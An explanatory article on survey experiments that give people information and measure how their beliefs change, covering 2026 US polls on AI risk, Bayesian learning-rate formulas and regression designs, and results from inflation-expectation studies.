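# Experiments on How Beliefs About AI Risk Respond to New Information

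## What these experiments measure

An information-provision experiment is a survey in which researchers give randomly chosen participants a piece of information, such as an official statistic or an expert forecast, and then compare their beliefs with those of participants who got other information or none. Economists have used the method to study how households and firms form expectations about inflation, house prices and recessions. More recently, researchers have used it to study beliefs about what AI systems can do, how many jobs they will take, and whether they could cause a catastrophe.

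The method is attractive because it lets researchers vary people's beliefs about something when they cannot vary the thing itself. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021) give the example of schooling in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, a survey of the economics literature. Researchers cannot change what a degree is worth on the labor market to see how students react, but they can tell some students what it is worth and leave others to their guesses. Similarly, researchers cannot make AI more or less dangerous for a study, but they can easily tell half of a sample what forecasters expect.

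### American opinion in late 2026

Polls show what people believe before anyone tries to change their minds. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults from a randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). Another 27% chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

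Seven months earlier, Pew had asked much the same question but also offered a "not sure" option. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% answered "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". The share answering "too quickly" is nearly the same as in AP-NORC's poll, so the "not sure" option seems to have drawn people away from the other two answers. But the polls also differ in date and panel, so comparing them can't confirm this.

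Other questions ask about AI in general. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel: 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares this question with four others, all from surveys with random samples. When a question offers a middle answer, many people choose it and fewer report a positive view. In Ipsos's October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, which offered no middle answer, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). All five surveys found more negative than positive views, so the direction of the result does not depend on the wording, but its size does.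 The ratio of negative to positive answers was more than five to one in Pew's survey and about four to three in Ipsos's.

### Four outcomes that surveys mix

The answer that AI development is "too fast" combines a belief about its speed with a judgement about how much speed is acceptable. A participant who moves from "about right" to "too fast" after reading about a new AI system may have learned that AI is more capable than they thought, or may have become more frightened of it without changing their view of AI itself. A study of belief change needs separate questions for at least four things.

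The first kind of belief is about what AI can do, now or by some date. These beliefs can usually be checked, either now or when the date arrives. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The survey covered people's understanding of current AI separately from timelines, probabilities and governance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2026, includes a looser measure, on which a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

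For the worst harms, the relevant belief about likelihood is a person's catastrophe probability, often called p(doom). This is the chance they give to AI causing human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Pollsters tend to ask for it in words. One-third of the respondents in the ABC News poll saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a June poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said that extinction from AI was likely. The two figures are hard to compare, even though they look close. Haaland and colleagues point out that two people can use a phrase such as "very low" for quite different quantities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might also reasonably call that a high risk and yet deny that extinction is likely.

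Worry about a harm need not track its probability. In September, Quinnipiac's interviewers asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC News poll two weeks later. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is a fair reading, but the figure doesn't show how large they think the risk is, since a person can be very concerned about a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing everything.

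The last measure is policy preferences, meaning what a person wants government to do. People can share these preferences even when their beliefs about risk differ. In the ABC News poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, yet Labow found that similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control. People who think extinction is likely also don't always make AI a political priority. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of the sample thought extinction was likely but still left AI out of their top two. Telling those voters that extinction is likely would not make them care more, because they already believe it.

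| Outcome | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about capability | Is AI developing faster than you expected? (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) | A slight majority: faster |
| Belief about likelihood | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? (ABC News, October 2026) | 33%: high risk |
| Worry | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
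| Policy preference | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) | 86% support, 9% oppose |

*Questions paraphrased.*

### Why polls cannot show what information does

Comparing people who have heard a lot about AI with people who have heard little can be a badly misleading way to judge whether telling people more would make them more or less pessimistic. The tables in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, illustrate the problem.

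Comparing users of AI with non-users suggests that information about AI reassures people, but comparing age groups suggests that it alarms them. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month or almost every day, 91% had heard at least a moderate amount about it, and 29% expected its effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative. Among people who had not used it at all, 53% had heard that much and 54% expected a negative effect. Adults under 30 had heard more about AI than those aged 65 and over (89% against 69%), and more of them expected a negative effect (47% against 30%).

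Neither comparison isolates the effect of information. People who follow AI news chose to follow it, and they differ in age, work, politics and temperament from people who don't. Attitudes can also affect exposure, since someone who already likes AI has more reason to use it and read about it. Statistical adjustment helps only with the differences that pollsters measured.

Pollsters make this mistake as well. In May, CBS News (2026) found younger Americans somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and its analysts suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason. That may be right, but the poll didn't test it. The age pattern itself is also uncertain, because two months earlier the Quinnipiac University Poll had found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs.

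Interviewing the same people twice removes some of these problems. The Annenberg researchers questioned 1,241 of their respondents in both late winter and summer. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting a negative effect on the country did not clearly change. This is a pre/post study, which compares people before and after a period of events, with no randomized comparison group. It establishes that opinion on data centers changed. But because everyone on the panel lived through the same four months, the study can't show what would have happened without the news, the local disputes or whatever else was responsible.

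Longer trends have the same weakness. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Better AI systems could explain part of the rise, but so could changes in what politicians on each side told their supporters.

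### One experiment from first question to last

Random assignment deals with the selection problem because the researcher chooses at random who gets the information, so participants don't choose for themselves. For example, *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) reports an experiment on inflation that surveyed nearly 20,000 people in the United States.

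At the start of the survey by Coibion and colleagues, whose text is in the appendix, participants in the first wave (May and June 2018) read that the survey was about their household's finances and their opinions about the economy. They gave their date of birth and gender and said whether they had any credit cards.

Before providing any information, the researchers asked participants what inflation they expected. This answer is called the prior. Without the priors, researchers can miss an effect completely. For example, an official forecast might put inflation at 2% when half of the participants expect 0% and the other half expect 4%. If everyone moves equally far toward the forecast, the average expectation stays at 2%, but researchers who know the priors can see that both halves responded.

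Random assignment then determined which information each participant saw. With enough participants, this makes the groups similar on average in everything that came before, including education, news habits, trust in government, and traits that no one measured. Any later differences between the groups must come from the information or from chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

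The piece of information is called the signal. The team used eight kinds, including the inflation target of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), the official statement of the committee that sets its interest rates, and news articles about that committee's meetings. The researchers then asked participants again what inflation they expected. This second answer is the posterior. The learning rate is the share of the distance from prior to signal that a participant covers. It ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the signal to 1 for someone who adopts it.

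The interpretation of the effect depends on the comparison group. A passive control group answers the questions without receiving any relevant information. It suits a practical question, such as whether an agency should publish a forecast or keep quiet. Its drawback is that the signal also draws the other group's attention to the subject, and perhaps gives them the small shock of learning that they were wrong. An active control group receives a different truthful signal on the same question. Haaland and colleagues cite an experiment in which Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart gave participants different expert forecasts of the likelihood of a recession. Both groups read a forecast and think about recessions, so the side effects should be similar and the groups differ in the content of the forecasts. An active control design also shifts the beliefs of people whose priors were already accurate,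 whereas the estimate from a passive control design depends mostly on people who were badly wrong. Sometimes, though, researchers have only one truthful figure to give, and could give a second group a different one only by deceiving it.

The questions that follow the measurement of posterior beliefs tend to get too little attention. Haaland and colleagues recommend asking participants how credible they found the information, and asking about related beliefs that it may have changed. A person who reads that AI systems can now do a programmer's job may revise both their expectations about employment and their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and also become more worried. An experimenter who measured only the worry would not know which belief, if any, had caused it.

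Many researchers ask the same people the questions again in a follow-up wave, usually one to eight weeks later, without repeating the information. Some also look at behavior. Coibion and colleagues recruited from Nielsen's Homescan panel, whose members scan the goods they buy, so they could compare what people said about prices with what they later spent.

### Why central banks wanted to know

For much of the twentieth century, central bankers had little interest in being understood by the public. *Monetary policy communications and their effects on household inflation expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2019) illustrates how far this had changed with remarks by two chairs of the Federal Reserve. In 1987 Alan Greenspan joked that he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence". In 2018 Jerome Powell began a press conference with a summary in plain English.

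The reason is that inflation expectations affect the economy. People who expect prices to rise have reason to buy sooner and ask for higher wages. Higher expected inflation also makes borrowing cheaper in real terms at a given interest rate, which gives a central bank another tool when its rate is close to zero and cannot fall much further. Weber concludes in slides on the subject that policy needs to manage households' expectations.

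A published message may never reach people, or it may reach them without changing their beliefs. In *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues ran a daily survey around the Federal Reserve's announcement of a new strategy. The share of people who had heard any news about monetary policy rose very slightly and fell back within days, and those who had heard about the announcement were no more likely than others to identify the strategy correctly. An information-provision experiment puts the message in front of participants, so it tests only whether the message changes beliefs once it reaches people.

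Companies, governments and research groups publish test results, forecasts and warnings about AI, and many of them hope voters and officials will take notice. They need to know whether a forecast changes what people believe about AI, and whether the new belief changes what people want done. Central banks asked the same questions about inflation.

The analogy with inflation has limits. A central bank can announce a target that it has some power to hit, and statisticians publish the inflation rate every month. No office publishes the probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers have to use estimates from experts who disagree with each other. Participants may also distrust the source. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A participant whose beliefs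 don't change after seeing a company's forecast may have understood the forecast but distrusted the company.

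## How belief updating is calculated

To interpret a change in someone's answer, economists compare it with a rule from probability theory for combining an old belief with new information. In its simplest form, the rule is:

posterior = (1 − w) × prior + w × signal

The number w is the learning rate. Suppose someone expects inflation of 8%, reads an official forecast of 3%, and has a learning rate of 0.4. Their new expectation should be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6%. They moved 2 of the 5 percentage points between their prior and the forecast, or 40% of the way.

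### Where the rule comes from

The rule is a special case of Bayes' rule, which takes the probability the person gave each possible value of inflation and multiplies it by how likely they would be to see this forecast if that value were true. These products, rescaled to add up to one, are the person's new beliefs.

The multiplication becomes easy if both ingredients are normal distributions (bell curves). Call the mean of the person's prior m and its variance v, which measures how unsure they are. Call the signal s, and suppose the person thinks that such forecasts miss the true value x by an amount with variance u. Multiplying two bell curves adds their exponents, so the new probability of any value x is proportional to:

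exp( −½ × [ (x − m)² / v + (x − s)² / u ] )

The part in square brackets is quadratic in x, so the result is another bell curve. Its mean is at its peak, where the bracket is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (x − m)/v + (x − s)/u = 0, and solving for x gives:

x = (1 − w) × m + w × s, where w = v / (v + u)

The learning rate w is the prior variance v divided by the sum of v and the signal variance u. It is higher when people are unsure of their own view, which makes v large, or trust the source, which makes u small. In the inflation example, a rate of 0.4 could come from a prior variance of 4 and a signal variance of 6, meaning the person thinks their own guess is typically off by 2 points and the forecast by about 2.4. If they thought their own guess was typically off by only 1 point, w would be 1/7 and they would move to 7.3%, while if they thought it was off by 4 points,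 they would move to 4.4%.

Real participants seem to update at least roughly this way. In Roth and Wohlfart's recession experiment, people who were less confident in their priors updated about twice as much as those who were more confident. But the experimenters did not assign confidence at random, and Haaland and colleagues caution that such tests are often only suggestive.

The variance u describes the participant's opinion of the source, which may have little to do with the source's actual record. A low learning rate could mean that the participant distrusts the source or is sure of their own view, so researchers have to ask about both.

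A signal also makes people more certain. The posterior variance is (1 − w) × v, so in the example the variance falls from 4 to 2.4. If the person then saw a second, independent forecast of 3%, the learning rate would therefore be only 0.29, and their estimate would fall from 6% to 5.1%.

### Estimating the learning rate

In principle, a single participant's answers reveal their learning rate: divide the change in their answer by the gap between signal and prior. In practice this is hopeless for anyone whose prior was close to the signal. Someone who moves from 3.1% to 3.5% after reading a forecast of 3% would have a learning rate of −4. Researchers therefore estimate an average rate across the whole sample with a regression. The one that Haaland and colleagues describe is:

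revision = b0 + b1 × (treated × gap) + b2 × treated + b3 × gap + error

The revision is the posterior minus the prior, and the gap is the signal minus the prior. "Treated" equals 1 for people who saw the signal and 0 for everyone else. The learning rate is b1. The coefficient b2 measures any shift among treated people that does not depend on their gap.

The last coefficient, b3, is needed because people who never saw the signal often move toward it anyway. For example, someone in the control group might mean to answer 8%, type 80% by mistake, and answer 8% the second time. If the signal is 3%, this person has closed 94% of the gap without learning anything. Such careless answers are equally common in both groups, so b3 accounts for them and b1 measures only the extra movement among people who got the information.

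Other researchers regress the posterior on the prior:

posterior = a0 + a1 × prior + a2 × treated + a3 × (treated × prior) + error

If people in the control group keep their original answers, someone whose prior is one point higher also has a posterior one point higher, so a1 is 1. Treated people put less weight on their priors, so their slope is flatter. If all treated people see the 3% forecast and have a learning rate of 0.4, their slope is 0.6 instead of 1, so a3 is −0.4 and a2 is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. When all treated people see the same signal, this regression is a rearrangement of the previous one, and a3 equals −b1.

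Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) used this second form in *Beliefs about Bots* to study beliefs about automation. They asked German tax advisers what share of the core tasks in four occupations could already be automated. Three of four randomly assigned groups then saw some or all of a government research institute's estimates, which included 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers. The final sample had 1,736 respondents. In the control group, which saw no estimates, the slope was close to 1, as expected. In the other groups, the slope was clearly flatter for tax clerks but hardly changed for tax advisers.

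Brüll and colleagues conclude that the information had a limited effect on beliefs about tax advisers, but by their figures, respondents who saw all four estimates raised their answers by 9.1 percentage points on average. Both results can hold if people raised their answers by similar amounts whatever their prior, because a parallel shift changes a2 but not the slope. The Bayesian rule instead predicts that someone who started at 20% should move further toward 62% than someone who started at 55%. The slopes are also harder to interpret because the full regression includes each person's priors about the other three occupations. A learning rate near zero is therefore weak evidence that beliefs did not change unless the average change is also near zero.

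A high learning rate can also be misleading, because both regressions count an answer as learning even if the respondent copied it from the screen or gave it to please the researcher.

### What each control group identifies

With a passive control group, the Bayesian rule implies that the signal changes a treated person's belief by w × (signal − prior), so the size and direction of the change depend on that person's prior.

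With an active control group, the difference in posteriors produced by the two pieces of information doesn't depend on the prior. Suppose one group reads a forecast that 14% of jobs are at risk from automation and another reads a forecast of 47%, two figures researchers have used this way. Someone with a learning rate of 0.4 would end up 0.4 × 33 = 13.2 points higher after the second forecast than after the first, whether their prior was 5% or 80%. Researchers can therefore estimate the average learning rate without asking for priors. If the average posteriors of the two groups differ by 11 points, the average learning rate is 11/33, or one third.

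Vilfort and Zhang (2025), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, formally analyze both designs. TSLS is two-stage least squares, the usual way of estimating how beliefs affect behavior. In an earlier version, Vilfort and Zhang (2024) dispute a common argument for active controls, that they identify effects for a broader population.

Passive-control and active-control designs both draw on everyone whose beliefs move, but a person's weight in the estimate depends on how far their initial belief was from the signal only when the control is passive. The two designs can also move the same person's belief across different ranges. If raising someone's estimate of a danger from 5% to 10% changes their vote but raising it from 40% to 45% does not, the designs can give different answers even when both are correct.

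Passive and active control groups have different weaknesses. People in a passive control group may look up the answer before they are asked again, because the first question made them realize they didn't know it. Vilfort and Zhang are less worried about this when the information is hard to get, such as a manager's salary, but a published forecast about AI takes seconds to find. An active control requires participants to find both signals equally credible. This is harder to achieve when the signals are further apart, because people may doubt the one that conflicts more with what they already think.

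The formula for the posterior variance gives another reason to use active controls. When both groups receive equally credible signals, their uncertainty falls by the same amount, so they end up differing in what they expect but not in how sure they are. With a passive control, only the treated group becomes more certain, so a difference in behavior could come from either the new estimate or the added certainty.

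### From beliefs to behavior

If people who think an AI catastrophe is more likely are also more likely to support regulating AI, a general distrust of technology companies could explain both. The correlation would therefore not show that the belief causes the support.

Random assignment offers a way out, because it changes beliefs and is unrelated to anything else about the participants. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. Two-stage least squares uses it in two steps. The first stage is a regression that predicts each person's posterior from the group they were assigned to, often together with their prior. The second stage is a regression of the outcome, such as support for regulation, on the predicted posterior instead of the actual one. The prediction contains none of the differences in posteriors that come from unmeasured traits. With two groups and no other variables, the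 whole procedure reduces to a ratio:

effect of belief on outcome = difference in average outcome / difference in average belief

Economists have used the method to measure several links between beliefs and behavior. Haaland and colleagues report that in Roth and Wohlfart's experiment, a 10-point increase in the perceived likelihood of a recession reduced planned consumption growth by 13% of a standard deviation. In another experiment, a 1-point increase in expected home price growth made owners 2.5 points less likely to sell within six months.

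The method works badly when the information hardly changes beliefs, which statisticians call a weak first stage. Suppose support for a law is 2 points higher in the treated group, with a margin of error of 2 points either way. If the information raised the average probability participants gave to a catastrophe by 10 points, the estimated effect is 0.2 points of support per point of belief, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.4. If it raised that probability by only 1 point, the estimate is 2 points of support per point of belief, with a range of 0 to 4. Even this range is too narrow, because the measured difference in beliefs also has a margin of error. If that difference is near zero, the estimate can become very large, and if it is negative, the estimate changes sign. Standard confidence intervals are unreliable in this situation.

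A more surprising signal produces a stronger first stage, but only up to a point. Haaland and colleagues note that respondents may find extreme information less credible and therefore update their beliefs less.

Even with a strong first stage, the information must influence decisions only through its effect on beliefs (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, 2025, *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*). Because the ratio has only one belief in its denominator, Vilfort and Zhang further require that the information influence decisions through that belief alone.

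This condition is demanding, and there is good reason to think that information about AI will often violate it. In the German experiment, some tax advisers saw estimates only for tax advisers and auditors but also raised their answers for clerks and assistants, which economists call cross-learning. If a forecast about AI changes several beliefs at once, dividing the change in policy preferences by the change in just one belief would attribute the combined effect to that belief. The error is larger when the forecast has a weak first stage, meaning that it barely changes the measured belief. Suppose reading the forecast raises support for a law by 1 point through some other belief. This adds 0.1 to the estimate if the measured belief moved 10 points, and 1 if it moved 1 point.

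Brüll and colleagues deal with the problem by reporting the combined effect of the average shifts in all four beliefs, without trying to separate them. Another option is to give both groups identical information about everything except the belief of interest, though Haaland and colleagues warn that the extra material can distract from the main signal.

### Whose effects the estimate averages

Beliefs affect some people's behavior more than others', so a two-stage estimate is an average that gives more weight to people whose beliefs move more. With an active control, the Bayesian rule implies that each person's weight is proportional to their learning rate times the difference between the two signals.

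Suppose that half of a sample has never thought about AI risk. These people have a learning rate of 0.8, and each point added to their estimated probability of catastrophe raises their support for regulation by 0.1 points. The other half follows the subject closely, with a learning rate of 0.2 and an effect of 0.5 points. The average effect is 0.3 points, but the two-stage estimate is (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.18. The estimate is lower because it weights people by their learning rate, and the half with the larger effect has the lower learning rate.

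This pattern is plausible in real experiments, because people whose decisions depend on a belief have a reason to inform themselves beforehand and so have less left to learn. One remedy is to compare only people with the same prior and the same learning rate, then average the results with everyone weighted equally. In five of six published economics experiments, this gives a larger effect than the standard method, and in two of them the effect is more than twice as large. The remedy works better with active control groups, because everyone gets a signal and researchers can observe each person's learning rate. Members of a passive control group get no signal, so researchers never see them update.

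Passive controls have a further problem because the same signal raises some participants' beliefs and lowers others'. If the first stage includes only treatment status, it predicts a shift in the same direction for everyone. Participants whose beliefs moved the other way then get a negative weight in the average, so the stronger the belief's effect on them, the lower the estimate. The estimate can even be negative when the effect is positive for every participant.

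Vilfort and Zhang examined four first stages that researchers commonly use with passive controls. Two of them, treatment multiplied by the gap and treatment multiplied by the sign of the gap, avoid negative weights under the Bayesian rule. The first gives extra weight to people with larger gaps. The other two add a separate treatment indicator, which allows negative weights when learning rates vary with priors. The two regressions that researchers use to estimate learning rates also include this indicator. It is harmless when the aim is to describe learning, but it can produce negative weights when the same regression serves as a first stage.

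The choice of version can change the findings. In a simulation of 10,000 people by Vilfort and Zhang, the safe versions gave an effect of 0.077 and the others 0.039, with 14% of people weighted negatively. They also reanalyzed an experiment by Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion that told firms that professional forecasters expected economic growth of 4%. There, the other versions seemed to overstate the effect. With the safe versions, the estimated effect on advertising budgets fell to a third of its size and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Vilfort and Zhang could not prove that negative weights caused the difference.

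Brüll and colleagues use one of the riskier forms of the calculation. This probably matters little in their case because between 89% and 99% of respondents, depending on the occupation, initially gave estimates below the institute's figure and so had reason to raise them.

### What the linear rule leaves out

All these calculations need a signal that is a number on the same scale as the belief. A video of a robot, a news story or an argument about why AI might escape human control has no such number, so researchers can't calculate the gap between the signal and a person's prior belief, or the share of that gap the person closed (the learning rate). They can still compare average beliefs between groups.

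A number on a different scale from the belief being measured does not help much in calculating updating. In the inflation experiment by Coibion and colleagues, one group read about unemployment. Vilfort and Zhang point out that some people think high unemployment goes with low inflation and others think the opposite, so nobody can say in advance which way a given person should move. Using AI test scores to study beliefs about catastrophe raises the same problem, since one reader may take a high score as a sign of danger and another as a sign that the engineers are competent.

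A bell curve also works poorly for probabilities near zero, because it extends below 0% and above 100%, where no probability can be. For an event that either happens or doesn't, Bayes' rule uses odds, the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. The table shows how a likelihood ratio of 5 changes different priors.

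| Prior | Posterior | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 35.7% | 25.7 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 |

All five people have learned the same thing and raised their answers, but the largest increase is more than 80 times the smallest. A person who starts at 50% and reads convincing evidence of danger should go higher, even if the expert consensus is 5%. The linear rule applies when the signal is an estimate to move toward, such as a forecast, but it gives the wrong direction when the signal is evidence.

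For catastrophe probabilities, measuring gaps in percentage points also gives a few participants far more influence than the rest. Suppose a passive control experiment uses an expert forecast of 5%, and one participant starts at 50% and another at 0.1%. Their gaps are 45 and 4.9 points. If the researchers multiply treatment by the gap in the first stage, weights depend on the square of the gap, so the first participant counts 84 times as much as the second at the same learning rate. Yet the first participant's 50% may not be a real estimate. Haaland and colleagues cite evidence that people who are unsure how to think about a yes-or-no question tend toward 50:50. Converting answers to the logarithm of the odds puts small probabilities on a more sensible scale, but the result is undefined for answers of exactly 0% or 100%.

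The rule accounts for distrust only when the participant thinks the source is imprecise, which raises the signal variance and lowers w. Many people instead suspect that a source is biased in a particular direction, and Haaland and colleagues cite research in which households corrected official inflation figures for the bias they perceived. If the person who expects 8% inflation and has a learning rate of 0.4 believes the government understates inflation by 4 points, they will treat an official 3% as 7% and move to 7.6%. The researcher, who sees a gap of 5 points and a revision of 0.4, will calculate a learning rate of 0.08. If the person believes the government understates inflation by 7 points, they will treat the figure as 10% and move up to 8.8%, away from the official number. This would look like stubbornness or backlash, although the person applied Bayes' rule correctly. People may react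 the same way when an AI company calls its own product safe, or dangerous, if they think the company has a commercial motive.

Some people also update less than Bayes' rule implies, which psychologists call conservatism. If the rule implies a learning rate of 0.8 and a person makes only half that update, their measured rate is 0.4. A perfect Bayesian who trusted the source less could have the same rate.

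## What experiments on inflation expectations have found

A participant may also have a low learning rate because they already knew the figure. Economists came to this explanation because the same message about inflation changed people's expectations a great deal in some years and countries and hardly at all in others. They also found that a message's effect depends on its form and source, and that people whose expectations change sometimes spend differently afterwards, though not always in the direction theory predicts.

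### A forecast and a food price

*The Price Is Right* (Armantier, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) reports an online survey of American adults from early 2011. Participants first said what they expected inflation to be over the next year. The researchers then asked a random half what they thought professional economists were predicting, and asked the other half how much food prices had risen over the past year. Three-quarters of each half then saw the correct answer, which was 1.96% for the economists' forecast and 1.39% for food. At the end, everyone answered the first question again.

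Most people's initial estimates were far off. Those who were later shown the correct answers had overestimated the economists' forecast by an average of 3.6 percentage points and the rise in food prices by 7.2 points. People revised their own inflation expectations by 0.39 points for each point by which they had misjudged the economists' forecast. Learning the actual rise in food prices had no detectable effect, although it corrected a larger error.

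The likely reason is that participants didn't think last year's food prices had much to do with future inflation. A surprising fact changes a belief only if people think it is relevant to that belief. A separate group in the survey answered questions about "the prices of things you usually spend money on" instead of inflation, and the food figure had a clearer effect in that group.

The main analysis covers only 325 people, 40 of whom were in the control group for the economists' forecast. People who saw the forecast lowered their expectations by 2.0 points on average, compared with 0.9 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that among people who saw the forecast, those with larger errors revised more, while the control group showed no such pattern.

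Of the people who saw the economists' forecast, 42% gave the same answer as before. People who had been unsure at the start moved more than people who had been confident (0.55 points per point of error, compared with 0.10), as Bayes' rule predicts.

How much people seemed to learn also depended on the form of the question. Armantier and colleagues asked participants for both a single-number forecast and the probabilities of different inflation rates. The average implied by the probabilities moved 0.10 points per point of error, about a quarter as much as the single number. Some participants apparently changed their single-number forecast but barely changed their probabilities.

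### Learning rates in the same units

The 0.39 figure differs slightly from a learning rate because it is based on the gap between the forecast and what people had thought the economists expected, rather than the gap between the forecast and people's own expectations. On average, people who saw the forecast had initially expected inflation of 5.4% and had thought the economists expected about 5.6%. Because these averages are close, 0.39 can serve as a rough learning rate, though it is probably low, since the two guesses would not have matched for every person.

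The 2018 experiment by Coibion and colleagues needs a different adjustment. They asked participants for probabilities before the information and for a single number afterwards, to avoid asking the same question twice. Even in the control group, a prior one point higher went with a posterior only 0.85 points higher. Among people who saw recent inflation, the Federal Reserve's target or its forecast, the posterior was only about 0.2 points higher. They therefore put about 24% (0.2/0.85) as much weight on their priors as the control group did, which makes the learning rate about 0.76.

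Effects in percentage points are harder to compare. In the same experiment, each of these simple figures lowered average expectations by 1.0 to 1.2 points relative to the control group. But the average prior was 2.5% and the figures were between 1.9% and 2.3%, so moving all the way to the figure would have lowered the average by at most 0.6 points. The change of question probably explains this, since the treated group's fall looks larger if the control group gives higher answers to the second question. A shift of that kind doesn't affect the ratio of slopes.

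In *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*, Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025) calculated this ratio for repeated experiments on households and firms in several countries. The table shows some of their results as learning rates.

| Participants | Date | Inflation at the time | Signal | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US households | 2018 | About 2% | Recent inflation | About 0.75 |
| US households | Late 2021 | Rising sharply | Recent inflation | About 0.25 |
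| Euro area households | Late 2021 | About 5% | Several | About 0.2 |
| Euro area households | Late 2022 | 8.6% | Several | Not distinguishable from 0 |
| US firms | January 2019 | Low | Recent inflation | 0.73 |
| US firms | February 2023 | Higher | Recent inflation | 0.52 |
| New Zealand firms | Late 2014 | Below 2.5% | Central bank's target | 0.55 |
| New Zealand firms | Late 2014 | Below 2.5% | Professional forecast | 0.95 |
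| Italian firms | 2012–2021 | Below 1% on average | Recent inflation | 0.45 |
| Italian firms | 2021–2023 | Above 5% | Recent inflation | 0.04 |
| Uruguayan firms | 2018–2023 | About 8% | Recent inflation or target | Not distinguishable from 0 |

Across all the experiments, each additional percentage point of inflation was associated with a learning rate 0.064 lower. The fitted rate falls from about 0.6 at 2% inflation to zero at 11.5%.

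I would not lean on that line for precise predictions.

The surveys measured beliefs in different ways, and the Uruguayan one didn't ask for new expectations until a month after giving the information. Its result of zero therefore doesn't distinguish firms that learned nothing from firms that learned something and forgot it. Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable because its design generally stayed the same between waves, but they still vary in strength. For example, the fall from 0.73 to 0.52 among US firms could be due to chance, since each wave included about 300 firms.

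### Why people stopped responding

*Inflation Expectations, Learning, and Supermarket Prices* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2017) had already found a version of this pattern by comparing two countries. The researchers showed inflation statistics to college graduates and supermarket shoppers in Argentina, where inflation was above 20%, and to online workers in the United States, where it was about 2%. The Argentines gave the statistics far less weight than the Americans did. This may be because people who live with high inflation have good reason to follow it, but the two countries differ in many other ways, including how much people trust official figures.

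Following one country over time removes most of those differences. Comparing Uruguay, where inflation stayed high, with New Zealand, where it stayed low, also helps. Uruguayan firms barely responded in any of four experiments between 2018 and 2023, while New Zealand firms responded in all four between 2014 and 2019. If people everywhere were growing tired of surveys or losing faith in experts, responses should have weakened in New Zealand too.

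Weber and colleagues considered four explanations for the decline in the United States and the euro area:

- **People became more certain of their own forecasts.** Bayes' rule would then imply smaller revisions. But the uncertainty in American households' forecasts stayed flat or rose slightly as inflation climbed.
- **People lost trust in the source.** Gallup polls show trust in the Federal Reserve drifting down since the early 2000s, with a temporary rise during the pandemic, and trust in its chair was similar in 2014 and 2023. This is loose evidence, since someone can distrust the chair and still believe the inflation statistics.
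- **People came to see inflation as more persistent.** They did, and this gives them more reason to keep track of current inflation. In the researchers' model, it should weaken the response to figures on recent inflation but not to forecasts. Responses to forecasts also fell, so persistence can explain only part of the decline.
- **More people already knew the figures.** Google searches for inflation and news coverage of it both rose with prices, and in January 2023 over 60% of euro area households reported paying more attention to inflation than a year earlier.

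The last explanation fits best. It also fits the American results, in which responses to information about recent inflation, which the news covered heavily, fell most, and responses to information about the Federal Reserve's target fell less.

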